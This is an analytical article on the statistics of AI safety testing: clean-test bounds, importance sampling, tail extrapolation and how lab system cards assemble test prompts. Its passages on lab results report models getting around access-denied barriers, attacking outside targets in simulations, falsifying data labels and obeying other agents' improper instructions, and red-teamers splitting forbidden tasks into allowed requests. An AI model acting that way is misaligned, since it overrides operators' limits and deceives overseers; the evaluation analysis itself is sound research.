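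In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) states the general result that a clean test puts no upper limit on the public failure rate if all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but the public uses constantly. Setting a limit requires an additional assumption that links the distribution of test inputs to that of public use.

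Kaur also compared two widely used sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user prompts. The attack prompts had an average text similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real prompts. This comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur notes that the attack prompts could still resemble real attackers' requests, but she knows of no large public collection of those requests.

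Near-duplicate prompts cause a different problem, because they make the effective sample size smaller than the number of prompts, *n*. If testers write 25 versions of one trick and the model resists the first, it will probably resist most of the others. Kaur uses the design effect from survey statistics, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family of near-duplicates and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 10,000 prompts in families of 25, with *ρ* at 0.1, it is about 2,900, which raises the limit from 3,000 failures a day to about 10,000. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in this kind of formula gives only a rough approximation.

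Anthropic's test on covert influence campaigns has ten conversations for each of sixteen scenarios. If a model passed all 160 conversations and they were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.9%. If instead the ten conversations in each scenario always came out the same way, the test would amount to sixteen trials, and the limit would be 17%.

Readers cannot always make this adjustment from published results. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which gives four failures among 328 prompts but is based on five sampled responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt from these figures, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

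### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur then asks how strongly a clean result should count in a model's favour. Her calculation compares an elevated failure rate, *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable rate, *p*ₛ, that is half as high. A clean run of *n* prompts has probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)^*n* at the elevated rate and (1 − *p*ₛ)^*n* at the acceptable one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

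*Λ* = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Multiplying the pre-test odds that the model has the elevated rate by *Λ* gives the post-test odds. When the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, each clean prompt lowers the odds by about half a percent, so 138 clean prompts halve them and 458 cut them to a tenth. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after 458 clean prompts, put the chance of the elevated rate at about 9%.

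These sample sizes depend on the acceptable rate. Halving the odds would take 77 clean prompts if that rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and 687 if it were 0.9%.

For rare failures, the number of prompts needed is approximately

*n* ≈ ln(1/*τ*)/[*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)]

where *τ* is the factor that multiplies the odds (0.5 to halve them) and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. A failure that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative ceiling on what is feasible. With *τ* and *r* both at 0.5, the formula then puts the boundary at an elevated rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, even a completely clean test of that size cannot halve the odds. At ten million conversations a day, 1.4 in 100,000 is about 140 failures a day.

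How much evidence a lab should demand depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, Kaur's decision rule requires those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the elevated failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Showing that a new model fails less often than an old one is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a lab would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each.

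A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than no failures, depending on the rates being compared. The table converts Kaur's results for a set of 520 prompts into odds, starting from even odds of 1. Values above 1 mean the elevated rate is more likely.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | Odds after no failures | Odds after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
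| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

No failures and one failure carry equal weight as evidence when the elevated rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. Below that, one failure is stronger evidence than none, though it can never more than double the odds in this comparison. At an elevated rate of 1%, one failure is evidence that the model's rate is acceptable, because we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate. With 100,000 prompts, the two results carry equal weight at an elevated rate of about 0.7 in 100,000.

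### Why skilled attackers can learn more per trial

The same formula applies to red-teaming, with the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds in place of the two failure rates. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) is one ninth. With a fixed set of prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds equally.

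A high attack success rate does not by itself make a campaign informative. If a campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time, its failure to break a model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Five failures in a row lower those odds by a factor of 7.6, which is less than the effect of one failure of the campaign in Kaur's first example. A campaign that breaks both kinds of model equally often provides no evidence about whether a model is unsafe.

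Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. Counting the hundred prompts as separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

A lab also has to know how often its attacks succeed against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. It can estimate the rate for unsafe models by attacking a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, labs routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than the reference model did. Even if the lab knows both rates, a failed campaign shows how well a model resists attack,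 not how often it fails for ordinary users.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers had studied this problem decades earlier. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a method that AT&T Bell Laboratories used to plan testing. An operational profile is a quantitative description of how people will use a system. For a telephone exchange, it might give the shares of ordinary, forwarded and emergency calls, so that testers can run each type in proportion to its use.

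A wrong operational profile can give a wrong reliability estimate even when the software is unchanged. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs article, reports that a large system's reliability in beta testing differed from what its developers expected from earlier tests, and attributes the difference to a change in the operational profile.

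In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked how much testing the most critical software would need. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. On average, a single test copy would run for about 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure.

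Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. It therefore has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours. If we count conversations instead of hours, 10,000 without a failure give an even chance that the next 10,000 will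 also have none. A system that handles ten million conversations a day gets through 10,000 in about a minute and a half, and its chance of a whole day without a failure is about one in a thousand.

Stronger initial beliefs would improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that such beliefs must have a scientific basis. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it already. They also warn that reliability varies considerably between users, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

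In a 2011 article looking back on their paper, they wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. More of the remaining doubt then concerned the testing equipment and the "oracle" that decides whether an output is correct, which is the grader's role in a safety test. They also denied that their argument set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

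### Sampling risky uses more often

A lab that cannot run millions of random conversations may still be able to choose test cases more efficiently through importance sampling. Testers oversample the cases that are likely to fail and weight each result by *P*/*Q*, where *P* is the case's probability in real use and *Q* is its probability in the test.

Suppose that questions about medicine doses make up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, that the model fails on 2 in 1,000 of them, and that it never fails on anything else. The overall failure rate is 2 in 100,000, or 200 failures a day at ten million conversations a day. A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 dose questions and has an 82% chance of showing no failures. Suppose the lab instead devotes half its test to dose questions.

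| Stratum | Share of real use | Share of test | Expected failures in test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | 1% | 50% | 10 | 0.02 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 0 | 1.98 |

Ten failures with a weight of 0.02 each add up to 0.2, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 2 in 100,000. The standard error is about a third of the estimate. A simple random sample would need about 500,000 conversations to be as precise.

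The gain depends on the failures being where the lab expects them. The lab does not know that the other 99% of its traffic is safe, and it now has only 5,000 clean conversations from it. By the rule of three, that traffic could still contain about 5,900 failures a day, twice the limit that 10,000 clean conversations would have given. A single failure among those 5,000 conversations would raise the overall estimate from 200 failures a day to nearly 2,200. As with post-stratification, the estimate also depends on having the right shares of real use.

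In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this method in which a program learns where the failures are. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The program first sampled all versions equally, then shifted towards values that appeared in versions answered wrongly, and repeated this ten times. For one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

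In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. The other gains were much smaller, usually between one and twenty times, and almost disappeared where the failures were spread out. Kim and colleagues also knew the exact probability of every version because they had defined the population themselves. A lab doesn't have a list of everything the public might write, or the probability of each item.

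Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted them by their probability under the original model. This matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

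Testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. When Angell and colleagues took the single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Harmless-looking changes in wording also greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but a reworded version had a 19% chance. A staff prompt can therefore be a poor substitute for a real user's request even if the two mean the same thing.

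The altered model, or any other replacement for the real distribution, can miss important failures, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If a failure is much less likely in the test than in real use, it gets an enormous weight the few times it appears, and the estimate becomes unstable. A search for prompts that trigger the rarest outputs may find none, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the estimate then often falls to zero.

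*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it needs no separate distribution. The method pauses at intervals and gives more of the remaining budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. It still needs a useful signal to identify those answers, and it does not supply any missing prompts.

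### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Extrapolation is used to predict failures that the test was too small to contain. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from a model's internal activity. On small models, importance sampling did better, and both outperformed simple random sampling. The comparison assumed a formally specified distribution of inputs.

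*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in a test. For each prompt, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

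As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that the worst 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst 0.1% have one of at least 1%. Between these points, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. The lab can make this forecast without having seen a prompt with an elicitation probability above 1%.

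Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within that range, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are useful for deciding which risks need more testing, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a claim about frequency. Each line is also based on only ten points, so a few unusual prompts can shift the forecast.

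The study assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. To ensure this, Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 prompts for each substance from a single instruction, then drew both the test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts from that set. They did not study what happens when users' requests differ from those of testers.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using a random 30% to predict the rest. Almost every request would have had versions in both parts, so their good results are much stronger evidence about new wordings of requests already in the 30% than about new requests.

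### Uses with no prompts

Neither importance sampling nor extrapolation can make up for a use that is absent from the sampling frame. Importance sampling requires *Q* to be above zero wherever a failure is possible in real use. For the invented chatbot's companionship conversations, *Q* is zero, so there are no cases to weight. Kim and colleagues guard against missed failures by mixing some cases from the original distribution into their test, but this works only if the lab can sample from that distribution.

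Extrapolation from staff prompts fails for a similar reason. A line fitted to the ten worst staff prompts predicts what a larger number of staff prompts would show. If staff never write about companionship, a forecast for ten million of their prompts contains no information about that use. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, though they note that users may use a more capable model in new ways. Replaying past conversations through a new model covers many more real uses, but the replayed sample can still miss very rare failures.

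A small random sample from the missing stratum can help more than a very large one from everywhere else. If the lab drew 300 companionship conversations at random and saw no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate there. Since companionship is 3% of public use, that would mean at most 3,000 failures a day. But at the chatbot's true rate of 50 failures per 1,000 conversations, the lab should expect about 15 failures in the 300, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in five million.

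## What lab safety reports say about their test prompts

Weighting a real evaluation set, or putting an upper bound on the public failure rate after a clean result, requires knowing how the set was put together. Survey organisations usually publish this information with their results. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the system card, where a reader would look for who wrote the prompts, what they based them on, how the lab chose which cases to keep, which languages and products it tested, and how well it thinks the results represent public use.

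Anthropic and OpenAI are frank about the limits of their results in the cards they published in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They give less detail about how prompts got into the test sets.

| Test set | Source of the prompts | How cases got in | Languages and setting | The lab's own caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: single requests | Not stated | 16 policy areas | Seven languages; API and claude.ai | Deliberately strict grading |
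| Anthropic: long conversations | Policy experts' specifications, acted out by a Claude model | Experts choose persona, aims and tactics | API and claude.ai | Scores not comparable between risk areas |
| Anthropic: automated audit | About 2,100 scenarios, mostly handwritten | Staff pick telling or dangerous situations | Mostly English; simulated settings | Scores mainly useful for comparing models |
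| OpenAI: Production Benchmarks | Production data | Existing models gave less than ideal answers | Model without system-level safeguards | Error rates not typical of real traffic |
| OpenAI: fixed jailbreak set | Attacker models | Attacks aimed at earlier models | Model without production safeguards | Results not typical of real traffic |
| OpenAI: factual errors | ChatGPT users | A user flagged an error | ChatGPT conversations | Error rates much higher than in production |
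| OpenAI: internal coding tasks | OpenAI staff | Past tasks that the lab could reconstruct | Codex inside the company | Not a direct measure of safety outside |

These descriptions go out of date quickly. Anthropic released its next versions on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.

### Prompts written by experts and models

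The table's most obvious gap is who wrote the single requests. In describing these tests, Anthropic lists the subjects and languages and refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 card for the method, but doesn't say who wrote the prompts, how many there are, or how they are divided among the policy areas.

That division affects the headline result. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Opus 5 on the API, and most of the gap came from one area, illegal substances. Without prompts in that area, the gap would have been much narrower.

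Anthropic discloses more about its long conversations. Policy experts specify the situations and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages, so the range of situations depends on what the experts thought of, and the wording is a Claude model's imitation of how a person would write. For disordered eating, the experts only read the long conversations and described what they saw, so there is no failure rate to weight.

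Outside testers add people but don't always widen the sampling frame. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but it worked on the same tasks that Anthropic had used for two earlier models. Gray Swan, another testing company, created its tasks independently and ran an automated attacker on them, so its results are better evidence about attacks that Anthropic's staff had not considered.

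The Trajectory Labs results also show a limit of scoring one request or one conversation at a time. In ten of the 11 possible breaks the testers reported, they had split a forbidden task into defensive or educational requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. A grader who saw only one of those requests would have found no failure. Four of the ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar material without Fable 5.1.

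Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect results more than the number of runs does. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Predicting the rate in real use would require knowing how often customers write each kind of instruction.

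Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. This rate, 0.17%, has a 95% margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but all 10,000 runs used the same task. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which Apollo's prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

### Real conversations chosen because they are hard

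OpenAI's Production Benchmarks include situations from deployed traffic, some of which a policy expert might never have thought to write. But OpenAI chose these situations because its existing models had not handled them ideally, so selection depended partly on the outcome that the test measures.

In an invented example, 1% of conversations are hard, and a model fails on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2.99 per 1,000 conversations, but its rate on a test set of only hard cases would be 200 per 1,000. A new version fails on 10% of the hard conversations and 0.2% of the rest. Its failure rate on the hard set would be half the old version's, but its overall rate would be 2.98 per 1,000, practically the same as before.

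Weighting could correct this if the lab had recorded its selection rates and had a random sample of the easy conversations. OpenAI's description of the benchmarks includes neither the selection rates nor the languages of the conversations.

OpenAI's test of factual errors uses ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in production because it concentrates on conversations where models tend to get facts wrong. The set also omits errors that no user noticed, and someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness or law is less likely to notice one. Some of the omitted errors may be more harmful than the flagged ones because the user believed them.

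Some tests of agents select cases differently, starting each one at a difficult moment. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has just run into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and should respect it. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%. These rates cover only tasks that meet a barrier. If one real task in 500 met one, and Astra behaved as it did in the test, it would try to get around the barrier in 38 of every 100,000 tasks. OpenAI adds that most of the situations were low-stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

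Anthropic also tests on samples of real traffic to measure how often its cybersecurity safeguards block legitimate work. For one test, it used conversations about finding software vulnerabilities that had been flagged by its linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. This set leaves out conversations that the probes missed. For another test, it took a general sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. This sample is closer to ordinary use, but using it to test Fable 5.1 assumes that people who bring security work to that model ask for much the same things as users of the older models did.

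### Why labs keep making their tests harder

One good reason for labs to choose difficult prompts is that easy sets stop being informative once nearly every model passes them, which developers call saturation. If two models each pass 999 of 1,000 prompts, the set cannot show which is safer. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier "Standard" evaluations had become relatively saturated.

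The replacement tests can saturate too. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Astra already scores 99.99% on one of the newer tests, which checks whether users can override a developer's instructions. HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers, was little more than a year old when the company wrote that the test was approaching a "noise ceiling", above which differences between models mean little.

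A nearly perfect score may reflect the attacks in the set as much as the model's strength. On OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions, the estimated success rate within fifteen attempts was 8.5%, even with Astra's safeguards on. The two tests count attempts somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gray Swan's attacks were harder to resist.

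Another response to saturation is to remove the easy prompts from an existing set. For GPT-5.2, an earlier model, OpenAI used an adapted version of StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. OpenAI left out the examples on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Suppose an old model fails on 40 of a set's 1,000 prompts, a new one fails on 20, and both pass the same 900. If the lab removes those 900, the failure rates rise from 4% and 2% to 40% and 20%. The ratio between the models is unchanged, and anyone who knows how many prompts the lab removed can recover the original rates. But if the next model fails on some of the discarded prompts, the shortened set will not show it.

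Frequent changes like these make it hard to track safety from one card to the next. OpenAI advises against comparing scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic replaced its whole suite on influence operations for Fable 5.1 and began to count partial help towards a harmful goal as a failure. For Claude Sonnet 5, it had updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with "evolving threat vectors and adversarial behaviors". Both labs partly solve the problem by running older models on the new sets, which gives a fair comparison within each card. But published failure rates could still rise over the years because the prompts got harder, even if ordinary use became safer.

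Labs also choose hard prompts to find faults they can fix. OpenAI says its simulated conversations about mental health helped it improve its models. Anthropic uses strict grading for single requests to see a wider range of possible failures.

Labs also have a practical reason to keep their prompts secret. If a lab published them, later models might train on them, and attackers could learn which tricks it already checks for. OpenAI guards against a related problem in its own training by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data. Some sets are public, such as Anthropic's open-source political test, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, so anyone can check which subjects it covers. A lab could also describe a private set without revealing any prompts, for example by publishing its size, its mix of topics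 and languages, and the share of cases that came from staff.

The hard sets cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI addresses that question separately, with a forecast from simulated deployment that the contents of its GPT-5.6 card list directly after the challenging prompts. OpenAI's October documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still have a section on challenging prompts. Finding out how well either kind of test predicts real failure rates requires checking the results against deployed traffic.

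### Differences between products and interfaces

Anthropic tested four models with harmful single requests on both the bare API and claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Fable 5.1 had the largest gap, with failure rates that differed elevenfold between the two. The failure rates in the table are 100% minus the harmless-response rates.

| Model | Failures through the API | Failures on claude.ai | API rate divided by claude.ai rate |
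|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 6.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11.3 |

All four models failed less often on claude.ai than through the API, but the improvement varied too much for a single factor to convert one rate into the other. The ranking also changed, since Fable 5.1 had the highest failure rate through the API and was practically tied for the lowest on claude.ai.

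Calculating a combined rate requires knowing what share of requests arrives through each product. If nine in ten harmful requests came through claude.ai and one in ten through the bare API, Fable 5.1's overall failure rate on these prompts would be 0.96%, and more than half of the failures would come from the API.

The claude.ai instructions also led Fable 5.1 to refuse 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while it refused none through the API. In long conversations, the instructions helped more on some subjects than on others. On child safety, the share of conversations that Fable 5.1 handled appropriately throughout rose from 84% through the API to 100% on claude.ai. On elections, it was 90% through the API and 88% on claude.ai, a difference well within the margin of error.

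Both test set-ups, the bare API and claude.ai, differ somewhat from what users encounter. Anthropic ran these tests without its real-time detectors and later monitoring, so harmful answers may reach users less often than the figures suggest. Companies that build on the API normally write their own system prompts. Anthropic encourages them to add safeguards for people in distress, but the tests don't measure how many do so or how well their instructions work. Claude.ai is open only to adults, but other companies may serve minors through the API if they meet extra requirements, and the tests leave out those products.

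Before the launch, Anthropic's experts noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope, and the company changed the claude.ai instructions to discourage this. This is a good use of testing. But if a lab revises its instructions after reading its test conversations and then scores them on the same scenarios, the new score will tend to be better than it would be on scenarios the lab had never seen. Testing the revised instructions on new scenarios would show how much of the improvement carries over.

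OpenAI reports a similar difference for agents working in simulated offices. Without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. The second ratio better indicates how much users would gain by switching from Sol to Astra, although the cases were still deliberately adversarial.

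OpenAI runs most of its safety tests on Astra without the surrounding safeguards, because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its safety bar. For its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI instead tested the complete safety system, in both standard and thinking modes, using prompts its staff designed to produce forbidden images. Testing the complete system covers more of the product than testing the model alone, but it provides no more evidence about ordinary requests.

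A lab may also apply the safety results from one version of a product to another. OpenAI did this with GPT-5's "thinking-pro" version, which used the thinking model with extra parallel computation. It judged the thinking model's safety results to be "strong proxies" and did not repeat the tests on thinking-pro. In the coverage formula, this means OpenAI assumed that the covered and uncovered products had nearly the same failure rate. That may well be right for two versions of one model, but the results from Anthropic's two interfaces are a reason to check the assumption.

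### The blind spots of Anthropic's automated audit

Anthropic's automated audit covers a wider range of situations than its other tests. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under study. It can play the user, invent tools and their results, give the model a real sandboxed computer, and return to an earlier point to try something else. A separate judge model scores each transcript on several dozen qualities. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions from about 2,100 scenarios. The scenarios include attempted misuse, temptations to misbehave, and routine work with simulated users.

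The audit has only two sessions per scenario, so near-duplicates affect it much less than they affect Anthropic's suite on influence campaigns. Even if both sessions from a scenario always had the same result, the audit would still be equivalent to about 2,050 independent trials.

Its scores don't measure how often a model would fail in public use. The judge scores every transcript on nearly every quality, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda. If only 2% of the scenarios give a model an opportunity for some kind of misconduct, a model that misbehaves every time it can will show that misconduct in only 2% of transcripts. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models and finds many of them hard to interpret in absolute terms.

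Anthropic also lists seven blind spots, two of which concern realism. The scenarios do not follow the distribution of real deployments, partly by choice, because this lets Anthropic concentrate on the situations it considers most telling or dangerous. Flaws in the simulated computers can also tip off the model that it is being tested, which is a measurement error.

Starting more audit sessions from records of real ones would improve the coverage of tasks. Anthropic does this with some records of its own staff's use, but only sparingly, because the audit can become too closely fitted to one situation and because a transcript from an older model contains steps that a new model might not have taken. Since these records come from inside the company, they also provide little evidence of how the public uses the model.

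The other five blind spots are parts of the target population that the audit covers thinly or not at all:

- very long tasks, in which a model may take many turns to go wrong, or may change its behaviour after the system has condensed its earlier work;
- work alongside other AI agents, which the investigator model can only imitate;
- conversations in languages other than English;
- subtle misbehaviour after a user has broken through the safeguards;
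- tasks that the model cannot complete without leaving its sandbox.

The list does not include estimates of how common these uses are, so a reader cannot calculate even the wide bounds that knowing the size of a missing stratum would allow. Anthropic could estimate some of the shares from its own traffic, such as the proportion of work that involves several agents or runs beyond a certain length.

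Results from OpenAI suggest that at least two of these gaps could matter a great deal. To study behaviour on nearly impossible tasks, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted an easier target that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that the test had only two planted services and is weak evidence about other settings. A model like Sol would look far safer in an audit with few nearly impossible tasks than in an audit with many.

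OpenAI's tests of contact between agents support the same conclusion. OpenAI placed models in a browsing task with a simulated message board full of improper instructions from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had designed and repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate for normal use. OpenAI also acknowledges that none of the measurements in the card captures a behaviour its staff noticed during internal testing, in which agents communicated with other agents working for the same user in the same Codex system.

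Because of the language gap, the audit gives too little weight to any misbehaviour that is more common outside English. Anthropic's seven-language tests do little to correct this because they consist of single requests. A model may decline a harmful request in Hindi or Arabic but still take a reckless shortcut halfway through a long task in the same language.

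## How staff and red-teamers differ from the public who use the models

A model's testers can differ from its users in more than language. OpenAI and Anthropic have studied how both the public and their own employees use their products. Comparing these studies shows which public uses a staff-written test set is likely to miss.

### What the public uses chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, draws on one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly selected conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them.

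By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were for practical guidance, including tutoring, how-to advice and health questions. Writing and information-seeking each made up about 24%, and technical help had fallen to around 5%. About 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

Over the whole period, 4.2% of messages were about computer programming and 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day. An earlier estimate, based on Reddit and Quora posts and online articles, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think those sources were unrepresentative.

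The study's own sample is also incomplete, since it leaves out business plans, people who were not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. Some of these gaps probably matter more for safety than for economics. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about a crisis than one about a recipe, and banned accounts are an obvious place to look for misuse. The low share of programming is also partly due to coverage, since many programmers use coding tools that the study excludes.

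ChatGPT's users are young and increasingly international. Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all adult messages. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Anthropic runs safety tests in seven languages, including Arabic but not Spanish or Portuguese, though Claude's users may have a different mix of languages. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of ChatGPT users, and each has at least a million active users.

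Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that practical guidance made up 7.74% of Australian non-work conversations, well below its share in OpenAI's global data. But the Australian conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from people who used a third-party chatbot and agreed to share their messages. The gap may therefore reflect who used that chatbot as much as how Australians use ChatGPT.

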